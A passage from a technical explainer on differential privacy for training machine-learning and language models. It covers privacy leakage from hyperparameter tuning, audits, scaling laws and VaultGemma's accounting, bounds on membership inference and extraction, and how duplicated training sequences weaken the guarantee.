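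Choosing the best random seed is also a form of tuning. Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same network 500 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 1 and identical settings. Accuracy ranged from 40.2% to 45.7%, with a mean of 42.5%. Engineers who kept the best run would gain about three percentage points over the mean by selecting among 500 private runs. The seed also determines the noise, so the noise hides nothing from an attacker who can work out which seed the engineers chose.

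### What a published setting can reveal

Leaving out the search would be harmless if the best settings never depended on individual records. Papernot and Steinke constructed an example in which they do. They trained a support vector machine, which separates two classes of points with a straight line, on 40 points in the plane. For each point, training minimises

$$\|w\|^2 + \alpha\,\max\{0,\,1-y(w\cdot x+b)\}$$

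where w and b define the line, x is the point and y = ±1 is its class. The weight α determines how heavily the loss penalises points that are on the wrong side of the line or too close to it.

The centres of the two classes are about six standard deviations apart, so a line separates them well, and raising α only lowers the accuracy. Papernot and Steinke then added eight copies of one outlier, a point that belongs to one class but lies among the other. With the outliers, accuracy was highest at an α of about 8. Anyone who sees the published α can therefore tell whether the outliers were in the data, even if the engineers train the final model with correctly implemented DP-SGD.

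This example strongly favours the attacker. The eight copies make up a sixth of the enlarged dataset, and tuning adds no noise and scores each α on the training points. The attacker also has to know the other 40 points well enough to predict the best α with and without the outliers. Among a million clinical letters, eight odd ones would hardly ever change which of seven learning rates works best.

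The example rules out any useful guarantee for a single record, even though it uses eight outliers and differential privacy gives a much weaker guarantee for a group of eight. If the tuning procedure is deterministic and the outliers are added one at a time, at least one addition must change the chosen α, because α differs between zero outliers and eight. For the two neighbouring datasets before and after that addition, the published α reveals with certainty whether the outlier is present, so no finite ε applies.

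Tuning can leak only a small amount of information, and Papernot and Steinke call hyperparameters a narrow channel. A choice among seven learning rates carries less than three bits, which is enough to reveal that a patient's letter was in the data but not its contents.

### An audit of private tuning

Xiang and colleagues tested how much a search leaks when every run in it uses DP-SGD. Their audit repeats a guessing game 2,000 times:

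1. Flip a coin to decide whether the training data include one extra record, the canary.
2. Run a private selection among models trained with random settings.
3. Show the attacker the winning run, including the noisy gradient from every step.
4. Let the attacker guess whether the canary was in the data.

The attacker's error rates give a lower bound on the true ε. For instance, an attacker who detects 40% of canaries with a 5% false positive rate shows that ε is at least about log(0.40/0.05) ≈ 2.1, ignoring δ and sampling error.

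Xiang and colleagues trained small image classifiers, each on 5,000 images from collections of clothing, photographs and house numbers. The searches varied the learning rate, clipping norm and number of steps, with the same privacy budget for every candidate. Every step used the whole training set, and δ was 10⁻⁵. The number of runs followed a logarithmic distribution with a mean of about 21. The table shows the lower limits for their strongest canary, an artificial record whose gradient has length C and points along a single coordinate. The ranges cover the datasets and two versions of the attack.

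| ε of one run | Proven limit for the search | Ordinary data and score | Ordinary data, attacker chooses the score | No other data, attacker chooses the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 0.54–0.88 | 0.52–1.11 | 1.17–1.19 |
| 2 | 3.59 | 0.99–1.41 | 0.91–1.19 | 2.09–2.36 |
| 4 | 6.79 | 1.91–2.13 | 1.74–1.99 | 4.28–4.68 |

With ordinary data and an ordinary score, the attack never found more leakage than a single run's budget allows. This attacker is stronger than most real ones, who would see only the finished model. Letting the attacker choose the score made little difference. Xiang and colleagues explain that the score comes from a private model, so its distribution is nearly the same with and without the canary. That explanation fails if the score uses private records directly. When the attacker also removed all the other training data, the lower limit on leakage exceeded the one-run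 budget every time, by 5% to 19%.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that tuning hardly leaks more than a single run in realistic conditions, but they call counting only one run "problematic in a rigorous manner". Their results support some tolerance of this practice, though less than the table may suggest.

The audit covered private selection, in which the number of runs is random and secret. Under the distribution it used, about one search in five has a single run, and half have six or fewer. Engineers who leave tuning out of the budget usually work through a fixed list of settings instead, where the worst-case privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of runs. Many also tune without noise, as in the support vector machine example, and the audit did not cover that.

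The attack was also too weak to detect all the leakage that a single run's budget permits. On the clothing images, it measured an ε of only 0.54 when one run had a budget of 1. The search may therefore have added leakage without pushing the measured ε above 1. It would be fairer to compare the result with the same attack on a single untuned run than with the theoretical budget.

A failed attack is also weak evidence about rare outcomes, as another example from the same paper shows. Each run has ε = 1 and produces A, B or C, listed from lowest to highest score. A single record changes the probability of B from 0.1% to 0.27%, and that of C from 27% to 10%. In a geometric search with 1,000 expected runs, this changes the probability that B wins from 0.0013% to 0.026%. The ratio is about 19, so the search has an ε of 2.96, just below the theoretical maximum of 3. But B wins at most once in about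 4,000 searches, so it would probably never win in an audit of 2,000 games.

To get closer to the worst case, Xiang and colleagues replaced each training run with a single draw from a normal distribution and simulated ten million games. For runs with ε = 2 and a geometric search with 100 expected runs, this attack gave a lower bound of 2.21 on the search's true ε, while their improved upper bound is 3.84. Part of the gap may come from the choice of score, since another arbitrary choice reduced the lower bound to 2.01, and they could not determine which score leaks the most.

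### Tuning on other data

A hyperparameter search that never uses the private records adds nothing to their privacy loss. The hospital's engineers could tune on published case reports and then train on the letters once. They would have to assume that the same settings suit both, and that the case reports really are public. Bao and Bindschaedler describe a similar tension in pre-training, where public data that more closely resemble the private data help more but are also more likely to contain something sensitive.

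The engineers must also choose the public dataset without looking at results on the letters. If they tune on three public datasets and keep the settings that work best on the letters, they are still tuning on the letters.

The loss of accuracy depends on how well the two datasets match. Wang and colleagues suggest public data as one way to find a learning rate, but their main accuracy comparison uses the same images for the search and the final training, so it does not measure this loss.

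### Transferring settings from small models

Wang and colleagues propose finding a learning rate on a narrow network and reusing it for a wide one. Without privacy, maximal update parametrisation makes this possible by scaling each layer's initial weights and learning rate with its width. They show that it fails under DP-SGD because the gradient is concentrated in a few directions, while the noise spreads over all of them. As layers get wider, the signal's share of each update therefore shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width. To correct this, they keep the ratio of noise to signal equal in corresponding layers of the two networks by adjusting the small network's noise multiplier and the clipping of each layer.

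In tests with five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, the best learning rate for ordinary DP-SGD fell by a factor of 5.7 as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. With the proposed scaling, it changed by a factor of only 1.6. At the largest width, accuracy was 41.8% with the scaling and 41.2% without it. Both figures use the best learning rate at that width, so they do not measure how much accuracy the large network would lose by keeping the small one's rate. With the scaling, that loss is probably small, because the best rate changed so little.

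The same paper also tests GPT-2 models trained to predict Shakespeare character by character. The training-loss curves for different learning rates kept the same order at 76 million and 788 million parameters, and a run took 11 minutes with the small model and 30 with the large one. The method covers changes in width but not in depth.

A smaller model takes less computing time to train, but the privacy accounting does not depend on the number of parameters. A small model trained on the letters therefore uses as much of the privacy budget as a large one with the same σ, q and number of steps. In this method, however, the small model needs more noise to match the large one's ratio, and a network a quarter as wide needs about twice the noise multiplier.

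Trial runs use less of the privacy budget when they add more noise. Suppose the hospital's final run uses every letter in every step and is 0.5-GDP, which is ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Seven trials with the same number of steps and twice the noise are 0.25-GDP each, and all eight runs together have ε ≈ 3.5. If the trials used the same noise as the final run, the total would be about 6.6. Wang and colleagues state that counting their search adds little to the budget, but the amount depends on the number of trials and on whether the engineers compose them or use private selection.

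### Optimisers with fewer settings

Engineers can also remove a setting altogether. Automatic clipping replaces the clipping norm with a rule that divides every gradient by its own length plus a small constant:

$$\bar g = \frac{g}{\|g\|+\gamma}$$

The result has length below 1 whatever the data, so the noise and the accounting work as before. Training changes little, because a low clipping norm C already shortens nearly every gradient to length C. C then only rescales the update, which the learning rate already does.

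Bao and Bindschaedler compared automatic and ordinary clipping on two image datasets. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 98.14% with automatic clipping and 98.15% with ordinary clipping. On clothing, it was 86.72% and 86.65%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with three runs per method, only a large difference would have been.

The learning rate is harder to remove from tuning. The Adam optimiser adjusts the step for each parameter, but engineers still have to set an overall rate. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the best rate for ordinary private Adam fell by a factor of five between the narrowest and widest networks. An optimiser that sets the rate by comparing losses on the training records, as well as using the noisy gradients, has to add noise to those losses and include them in the privacy budget.

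### Scaling laws and the case of VaultGemma

Scaling laws predict good settings from earlier experiments, so developers may not need to run trials on the private data. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, using the default BERT dataset of about 3.3 billion words. With clipping but no noise, the same learning rate was best at every model size. The best rate fell only gradually as noise increased, so three learning rates were enough for the noisy runs.

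They fitted a function to these runs that predicts the loss from the model size, the number of steps and the ratio σ/L, where L is the batch size. Engineers planning a private run list the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that they have enough compute to run. They use the accountant to find the σ/L that each combination needs to meet the privacy budget, then use the function to predict its loss. The only information this calculation uses about the private data is the number of records.

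The approach assumes that a law fitted to one body of text holds for another, and that σ and L affect the loss mainly through their ratio. Moderate errors should raise the loss only slightly, because McKenna and colleagues found that a wide range of settings came within 1% of the best loss. They do not compare the predicted settings with a direct search on a different private dataset, so the accuracy lost by relying on the law remains unmeasured.

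The VaultGemma team, which includes McKenna, adopted this framework but fitted its own law. It tried seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level, and trained each configuration for five different numbers of steps. The final model's loss was within 1% of the law's prediction. *VaultGemma* does not state which data the trial runs used, and this cannot be inferred from the BERT dataset in McKenna and colleagues' paper because the VaultGemma team ran new experiments. The accounting section of *VaultGemma* describes the rule for neighbouring datasets and the accountant, but does not mention the trials.

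If the trials used only other text, ε = 2 is the complete budget. If they used the 13-trillion-token training mixture, they also belong in the budget and could account for most of it. McKenna and colleagues kept the batch at 1,024 examples and imitated larger batches by matching σ/L. VaultGemma's final run has a ratio of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so matching it with a batch of 1,024 would require a σ of about 0.0012, which is far too little noise to hide a record.

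Each of VaultGemma's roughly 12.7 billion sequences would have about a 1% chance of entering such a trial over the 128,000 steps that McKenna and colleagues used. That chance is around a hundred million times the published δ. Anyone who saw the trial's gradients could recognise a sequence that entered it. The VaultGemma team may have used larger batches in its trials, so this calculation only illustrates how much privacy trials of this kind could lose.

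Even in that case, the practical leak would probably be tiny, because the public sees only a handful of settings fitted to many runs, not the trial models. But no privacy proof backs that judgement. The published documents support ε = 2 for VaultGemma's final run, taking its settings as given.

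## What the budget implies for membership inference and extraction

The patient in the hospital example asked whether a stranger could extract the text of a letter. The trade-off function f gives an upper limit on the chance of this, and on the stranger's success at the simpler task of telling whether the letter was in the training data. The limit for extraction also depends on how easily the stranger could have guessed the text without the model.

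### The limit on membership inference

Researchers usually score a membership attack by its advantage, which is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Random guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1. At a false positive rate of α, the detection rate is at most 1 − f(α), so no attack can have an advantage above

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \max_{\alpha}\,\big(1-\alpha-f(\alpha)\big)$$

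Under μ-GDP, the attacker's task is at least as hard as telling N(0,1) from N(μ,1). The threshold with the greatest advantage lies halfway between the two means, at μ/2. The attacker then wrongly flags a share Φ(−μ/2) of the absent records and detects a share Φ(μ/2) of the present ones, which gives

$$\mathrm{Adv}(G_\mu) = \Phi(\mu/2)-\Phi(-\mu/2) = 2\Phi(\mu/2)-1$$

For μ = 1 this is 0.38. If the record was equally likely to be in or out, the attacker guesses correctly at most 69% of the time.

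Under pure ε-differential privacy (δ = 0), the curve has two straight segments that meet at α = 1/(e^ε + 1). The advantage reaches its maximum there, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2), which is 0.76 for ε = 2 and 0.9993 for ε = 8. With δ above zero, the maximum becomes δ + (1 − δ)tanh(ε/2).

The tanh formula gives a very loose bound for Gaussian noise. A Gaussian run with ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 0.5 and a maximum advantage of 0.20, about a quarter of the bound from ε and δ alone. At ε = 8, the maximum advantage is 0.60, while the formula gives 0.9993. Developers can find the exact value without computing the whole curve. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) points out that Adv(f) is the δ that the accountant returns for ε = 0.

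### The same limit for counterfactual memorisation

Counterfactual memorisation is the average score on a text for models that trained on it, minus the average score for models that did not. If the score h always lies between 0 and 1, like the share of tokens a model predicts correctly, an attacker can turn it into a membership test by answering "in" with probability h. The test's detection rate is then the first average and its false positive rate is the second, so counterfactual memorisation equals the test's advantage and cannot exceed Adv(f). This bound holds for every choice of the other training records, so it also holds on average over them.

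The letter in the earlier example had a memorisation score of 0.6. A score this high requires μ of at least 1.68, so a run with μ = 1 could not produce it.

Che and colleagues proved that the limit cannot be improved, even for the scores practitioners compute from a model's predictions on the record. They also showed that the limit fails for unbounded scores such as log-loss. Differential privacy limits how much an outcome's probability can change, but if the loss in that outcome can be arbitrarily large, even a small change in its probability can shift the average loss by any amount.

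### From membership to extraction

Suppose a letter contains a secret z, such as a phone number, and the attacker knows everything else in the training data and how likely each possible value of z is. The baseline κ is the attacker's best chance of guessing z without a model trained on the letter. If the attacker may guess several values, κ is the combined probability of the most likely ones.

The limit on extraction follows in three steps.

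1. Fix one possible value of z and consider all the models from which the attack would recover it. Training produces such a model with probability p_out(z) if the letter is absent and p_in(z) if it is present. The definition of f-DP gives p_in(z) ≤ 1 − f(p_out(z)).
2. If the letter is absent, the model does not depend on z, so the attacker's guess is right with probability at most κ. Averaged over the possible secrets, p_out(z) is therefore at most κ.
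3. The function 1 − f is increasing and concave. Its average over the secrets is therefore no greater than its value at the average of p_out(z), which is at most 1 − f(κ).

The attack succeeds with probability at most

$$1-f(\kappa)\;=\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa)+\mu\big)\quad\text{for }\mu\text{-GDP},\qquad 1-f(\kappa)\;\le\;\delta+e^{\varepsilon}\kappa\quad\text{for }(\varepsilon,\delta)$$

When κ is large, the other segment of the (ε, δ) curve gives a lower limit, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − κ).

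An extraction attack behaves like a membership test with a false positive rate of κ. Recovering the phone number is evidence that the letter was in the data, because an attacker without a model trained on the letter would get the number right only with probability κ.

### Reconstruction robustness

This type of bound goes back to *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022), which studies attackers who know every training record except one. A training algorithm is reconstruction robust if no such attacker can come within a chosen error of the missing record with more than a chosen probability. The paper proves that, under pure ε-differential privacy, the attacker succeeds with probability at most e^ε·κ, where κ is the success rate of the best attack that ignores the model.

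They also proved a converse, that an algorithm must be differentially private if it prevents exact reconstruction well enough even when the attacker has narrowed the record down to two candidates, whatever those are. Membership inference is essentially this two-candidate case, and reconstruction becomes harder as the number of candidates grows.

For Gaussian noise, Balle and colleagues used Rényi divergences, which lose accuracy when converted to a bound on reconstruction success. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) avoids this loss by working directly with the output distributions of DP-SGD. It computes the highest probability an event can have with the record in the data if its probability without the record is at most κ. This maximum is 1 − f(κ), where f is the trade-off function, estimated by simulation. With ten equally likely candidates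 (κ = 0.1) and μ = 2, the Rényi formula permits a success rate of 99%, whereas 1 − f(κ) is 76%.

One test of the limit used an attack on image classifiers. The attacker has ten candidate images and sees the noisy gradient from every step. At each step, the attacker subtracts the gradients of the known records and measures how well the remainder lines up with the gradient each candidate would have produced. After the last step, the attacker picks the candidate with the highest total. For ε of 1, 10 and 100, this attack came very close to the limit on a network trained on every record at every step.

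The bound is therefore realistic for someone who watches training and has a short list of candidates. The gap between the bound and the attack's measured success widened as Hayes and colleagues raised ε and the number of candidates. Someone who can only prompt the finished model has far less information, so the bound may greatly overstate their chance of success.

Their experiments also show that ε alone does not determine the risk. They compared 100-step runs, all with ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With ten candidates, the limit was about 20% at a sampling rate of 0.01 and about 35% at a rate of 0.99. A single (ε, δ) pair fixes only one point of the privacy curve, but the limit on extraction depends on the curve's height at κ.

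Kulynych and colleagues gave the general proof for any f-DP algorithm and extended the bound to re-identification and to inferring a single attribute. They applied it to the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, which has ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Their bound limits an attack's gain over guessing to 52 percentage points, compared with 73 under a Rényi analysis and more than 99 under the standard formula. Developers can use the tighter bound to add less noise for the same limit on attacks. When Kulynych and colleagues capped the gain from reconstruction at 15 points in one test on GPT-2, sentiment classification accuracy was 70% with their bound and 52% with the Rényi analysis.

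### Three secrets at ε = 2 and ε = 8

The table applies the formulas to three secrets, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and an attacker who gets one guess. The "pair only" columns use only the run's (ε, δ). The "Gaussian" columns use the Gaussian curve with the same ε and δ, which has μ = 0.50 for ε = 2 and μ = 1.67 for ε = 8.

| Secret | Baseline κ | ε = 2, pair only | ε = 2, Gaussian | ε = 8, pair only | ε = 8, Gaussian |
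|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely values | 50% | 93% | 69% | 99.98% | 95% |
| Random four-digit code | 0.01% | 0.075% | 0.065% | 29.8% | 2.0% |
| Random ten-digit number | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

An ε of 8 gives almost no protection against membership inference, but it still protects a random ten-digit number that appears in only one training record. Ignoring δ, including that record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 3,000. An attacker's chance of guessing the number can therefore rise from one in ten billion to at most about one in 3.4 million.

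A small ε does little to stop an attacker from guessing a fact with two likely values. Suppose a letter says whether a patient smokes, and half of all patients do. Someone who has never seen the model can guess correctly half the time, and even ε = 0 can't push the success rate below this baseline, κ.

In the bottom row, nearly all of the "pair only" limit comes from δ. A δ of 10⁻⁵ permits an algorithm that exposes the whole record once in 100,000 runs, which is far more likely than guessing ten digits. VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ lowers the limit for the same ten-digit number to 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Developers who want to protect random strings therefore need a δ that is small compared with the risk they will accept, as well as with one over the number of records.

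The Gaussian columns are exact if every record takes part in every step. With sampling, the central limit formula can underestimate the extraction limit at very small κ, just as it underestimated VaultGemma's ε. When κ is almost exactly the baseline for a ten-digit number, the formula gives VaultGemma a limit of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the rare event described earlier shows that the true limit, 1 − f(κ), is at least 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. For secrets this hard to guess, developers should compute the limit with a numerical accountant or the (ε, δ) formula.

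The rule for neighbouring datasets also matters, mostly for easily guessed secrets. The 93% in the table applies under add-or-remove. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, use replace-one and obtain, for a single target and δ = 0,

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1+1/\kappa}$$

A privacy budget of ε limits the increase in the attacker's odds to a factor of e^ε. For two equally likely values and ε = 2, the odds rise from 1 : 1 to at most 7.4 : 1, a success rate of at most 88%.

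Swanberg and colleagues also calculated how small ε must be to protect a given secret, meaning that the attack closes no more than 5% of the gap between the baseline and certainty. For a random nine-digit number, ε can be as high as 17.8. The limit is 2.37 for the most predictable name in a collection of company emails, where the surrounding text makes some names easy to guess, and 0.25 for the most common nine-digit password. By their formula, the baseline is about 0.5% for that name and about 19% for that password.

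### A threshold in bits

Che and colleagues adapted the bound to language models. Their attacker may send any number of prompts, choose each after seeing the earlier answers, and use any decoding method. Only the final list of m candidates counts against κ. Sampling n completions of a prompt is the special case m = n. If the attacker can check each candidate elsewhere, as with a card number, m is the number of candidates they have the resources to check.

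They state the result in terms of min-entropy, which measures how hard the most likely value is to guess. If that value has probability p, the min-entropy is H = −log₂ p bits, and m guesses succeed with probability at most m·2^(−H). Under pure ε-differential privacy, extraction stays at or below a chosen risk τ of up to 50% whenever

$$H \;\ge\; \varepsilon\log_2 e + \log_2(m/\tau)$$

To limit an attacker with one guess to a 1% chance of success, a secret must have at least 9.5 bits of randomness at ε = 2 and 18.2 bits at ε = 8. A random four-digit code has 13.3 bits, so it is safe by this standard at ε = 2 but not at ε = 8. A random ten-digit number has 33.2 bits and would be safe at ε = 8 even if the attacker could check 30,000 candidates. Each additional random digit allows ε to rise by 2.3 at the same risk.

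The threshold is exact for secrets whose values are all equally likely. If the min-entropy is any lower, some ε-differentially private algorithm lets an attacker exceed the risk τ. One algorithm that reaches the limit publishes a single four-digit code, chosen at random if the letter is absent. If the letter is present, the algorithm publishes the letter's own code with probability 0.074% instead of 0.01%. This satisfies ε = 2, and an attacker who guesses the published code succeeds exactly as often as the bound allows.

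So no general formula based only on ε and κ can guarantee less extraction. Models trained with DP-SGD may still leak less than this, since the algorithm in the example is designed only to publish a code. When some values of the secret are more likely than others, the threshold is still sufficient, but it can be stricter than necessary if the attacker has several guesses. The formula treats every guess as if it were as likely as the best one, so it can overstate κ by a factor of up to m.

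### Choosing the baseline

The baseline has to include everything the attacker knows apart from the letter's effect on the model. If a patient's phone number also appears in another patient's record, the attacker may learn it from there, so κ is high even though the number looks random. Pre-training data also count towards the baseline. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a developer could make a release look safer than it is by assuming too low a baseline.

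For free text, a language model that was not trained on the record can be used to estimate κ, but an attacker may have information about the patient that the model lacks. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) regard this as a general weakness of bounds that start from a prior, because nobody can accurately estimate the prior for natural language.

The baseline also depends on what counts as success. If an attacker needs at least eight of ten digits to be correct, a single guess succeeds for 3,736 possible numbers, which raises κ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. At ε = 8 and δ = 0, the limit rises from 0.00003% to 0.11%.

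When a yes-or-no fact is rare, the extraction bound is almost uninformative about the few people for whom it is true. If one patient in 10,000 has a disease, the best blind guess is that a given patient does not have it, so κ is 99.99%, not 0.01%. The odds are more informative. Under replace-one with δ = 0, an attacker's belief that a particular patient has the disease can rise from 0.01% to about 0.07% at ε = 2, and to 23% at ε = 8.

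A developer who cannot justify a particular baseline κ can use the membership limit. Since 1 − f(κ) − κ is never greater than Adv(f), no extraction attack can beat guessing by more than the membership advantage, whatever the secret is. For a hospital run with μ = 0.5, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. This is a weak bound for a ten-digit number, but it requires no assumption about what the attacker knows.

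### Private models that still reproduce protected text

Liu and colleagues argue that indistinguishability and inextractability do not imply each other. Indistinguishability means that training with and without a record gives similar results, and both differential privacy and the failure of membership attacks are evidence of it. Their definition of inextractability requires that an attacker need at least 2^b queries on average to make the model produce any protected passage of a given length. This definition uses the absolute probability of producing the passage and does not adjust for how easy the passage would have been to guess.

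Membership inference and extraction can each succeed without the other, as two artificial algorithms show. The first ignores a hospital's letters and returns a public model that completes doctors' stock phrases. It has ε = 0, yet anyone can extract those phrases from the model, and they also occur in the letters. The second publishes only whether a particular letter is in the dataset, so it reveals that letter's membership with certainty but none of its text.

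The proofs in *Beyond Indistinguishability* are less direct. They compare the upper limit on membership advantage with the upper limit on extraction, and show that the extraction limit is the higher of the two whenever κ is above

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{3e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

This expression is always below one third. But comparing two upper bounds does not prove that any algorithm reaches them, so the artificial algorithms are better evidence for the conclusion.

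The baseline κ, the attacker's chance of guessing the text without the record, resolves the apparent conflict with the extraction bound. Che and colleagues note that if a private algorithm lets an attacker succeed with probability above τ, then 1 − f(κ) must also be above τ. For pure ε-differential privacy and τ up to 50%, this means κ > e^(−ε)τ. If an attacker extracts a passage from an ε = 2 model more than half the time, the attacker could have guessed it at least about 6.8% of the time without the record. Any text that is extractable from a private model must therefore be fairly easy to guess. This reasoning covers only cases that fit both papers' definitions, because one paper counts queries and the other counts candidates on a final list.

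The appropriate measure depends on the harm. A patient loses little privacy if a model produces a sentence that it would have produced without that patient's record. A publisher may object to a model that recites a famous book even if the model would have learned the text from quotations elsewhere, and differential privacy for single records is poorly suited to preventing that.

The same distinction explains some conflicting findings about whether membership inference predicts extraction. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on emails and compared four membership signals with the probability of extracting each passage. Signals based on the model's raw confidence in a text tracked extraction more closely than signals that corrected for the text's predictability. Raw confidence is close to what determines extraction, while the corrected signals isolate the effect of training on the text. Scores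 based on loss can still miss text that an attacker can extract, so they are not a safe substitute for an extraction test.

### The effect of tuning

Tuning weakens both limits. For a secret with κ = 10⁻⁶, such as a random six-digit number with one guess or a ten-digit number with 10,000 guesses, a single training run with μ = 1 limits the chance of extraction to Φ(−4.75 + 1), or about 0.009%. Ten such runs together are 3.16-GDP, which raises the limit to Φ(−4.75 + 3.16), or about 5.6%. The maximum membership advantage rises from 0.38 to 0.89.

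These limits hold even if the engineers publish all ten models. Che and colleagues prove the extraction bound for that case. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) likewise calculates a bound on reconstruction from the sampling rate and noise of every run counted against the training data's privacy budget.

If the engineers release only one of the ten models, a simple argument gives a much tighter upper limit on extraction. The argument is not a published theorem. It uses only the limit for a single run and the union bound, by which the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities.

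Imagine that the attacker could try the attack on each of the ten models separately. For each model, the attack succeeds with probability at most 1 − f(κ). An attack on the released model can succeed only if the attack on at least one of the ten would have succeeded. So for k runs

$$\Pr[\text{extraction from the released model}] \;\le\; k\,\big(1-f(\kappa)\big)$$

With k = 10 and μ = 1, this is about 0.09%, some 60 times lower than the limit from composition.

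The argument has three conditions:

- The engineers fix the settings of all the runs in advance, or at least choose them without using the private records. Otherwise a later run could pick up information about the secret through its settings, and the limit for a single run would no longer apply to it.
- Each run uses fresh randomness and satisfies its own f-DP guarantee.
- The attacker sees one model, and possibly which setting won, but not the other models or their scores.

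The engineers may choose the winner by any rule, even one that scores the models on the raw training letters without noise, because the sum covers every possible choice. The number of runs may also be random, as in private selection, if the engineers draw it independently of the data. In that case, k is the expected number of runs.

Engineers who choose each setting after seeing earlier results can still use a version of the argument if they pick from a finite list fixed in advance and try each setting at most once. The search can then be treated as if a model had been trained for every setting on the list, and the engineers were only choosing which models to look at. The released model is one of these, so k becomes the length of the list. For 200 possible settings with μ = 1 each, the limit is about 1.7%, however few the engineers try.

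None of this helps against membership inference. An attacker who guesses whether a record was in the training data of a single 1-GDP model can be right 69% of the time, and multiplying that by ten gives a bound above 100%. Choosing among models can in fact reveal membership completely. Suppose the engineers release the first model if a certain letter is in the data and the second if it is not. Anyone who knows the rule and sees which setting was chosen can tell with certainty whether the letter was there. The chance of extracting the six-digit number from the released model is still at most 0.09%, because the choice among ten models can reveal little about a number with a million possible values.

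The union bound is equally useless for a secret with two likely values. For ten runs with μ = 1, it is tighter than composition only if κ is below about 0.8%.

Each of the hospital's thirty runs has μ = 0.5. The limit on the probability of extracting a random six-digit number is 0.001% for a single run. For all thirty, it is 0.03% by the union bound and 2.2% by composition. The patient can rely on the 0.03% if the engineers wrote down all thirty combinations of learning rate and stopping point before they started and published only the winning model. If they adjusted the settings as they went, the patient can rely only on the 2.2%. In both cases, the best limit on membership advantage is 0.83, compared with 0.20 for a single run.

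## Which data, copies and releases the guarantee covers

All the limits on membership inference and extraction apply to one privacy unit. A patient's letter may span several units, appear in the data more than once, or share its facts with other people's letters. Each of these weakens the protection a given ε provides.

### VaultGemma's unit

VaultGemma's privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to the *VaultGemma* report, the team drew documents from many source datasets and gave some sources more weight, so a single document can enter the training mixture up to seven times, though for most sources the figure is below three. The team then packed the documents into sequences, joining short ones and splitting long ones. The guarantee of ε = 2 applies to the resulting sequences, and two identical sequences count as separate units.

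A document of 5,000 tokens therefore spans five or six units, depending on where the boundaries fall. If the team drew it seven times, up to 42 units contain parts of it. A phone number that appears once in the document is usually in seven of them.

Google explained when it announced *VaultGemma* that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain. Group privacy covers the cases in between.

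### The cost of k copies

Let D₀ be a dataset without a certain text and D_k the same dataset with k copies of it. Adding the copies one at a time gives a chain of neighbouring datasets, and the definition of differential privacy applies to every link:

$$\Pr[M(D_k)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_{k-1})\in S]+\delta\;\le\;\cdots\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_0)\in S]+\delta\big(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\cdots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\big)$$

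The bracket has k terms, none larger than e^((k−1)ε), so the k copies together have a guarantee of (kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ). For seven copies in VaultGemma, this gives ε = 14 and δ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Summing the terms exactly lowers δ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

If a run is μ-GDP for one copy of a record, it is kμ-GDP for k copies. If every record takes part in every step, the copies shift the gradient sum by up to kC instead of C, while the noise stays the same. Copies weaken the guarantee more than extra runs do, because each run has fresh noise. If the hospital's run is 0.5-GDP for one copy of a letter, it is 3.5-GDP for seven copies, while seven such runs with one copy each are 1.32-GDP in total.

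At ε = 14, the bound offers no useful protection against membership inference, but it still protects a secret that is hard enough to guess. The table applies the extraction limit δ + e^ε·κ to a random ten-digit number in VaultGemma's training data, assuming one guess and using the exact sum for δ.

| Copies | ε | δ | Limit on extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 6 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
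| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.014% |
| 9 | 18 | 0.0011 | 0.77% |
| 11 | 22 | 0.062 | 42% |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 | above 100% |

With seven copies, an attacker has at most about a one in 7,000 chance of recovering the secret. At twelve copies, the formula no longer limits that chance, and composing the exact curves gives a limit of 92%, which is hardly better. At thirteen, δ alone exceeds 1, so the formula gives no limit for a secret of any length. For a random four-digit code, the formula stops giving a limit at just five copies.

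Che and colleagues express the same trade-off in bits. Under pure ε-differential privacy, a secret needs ε·log₂e more bits of randomness for each additional copy. At ε = 2, that is 2.9 bits, a little less than one decimal digit.

### Tighter accounting for copies

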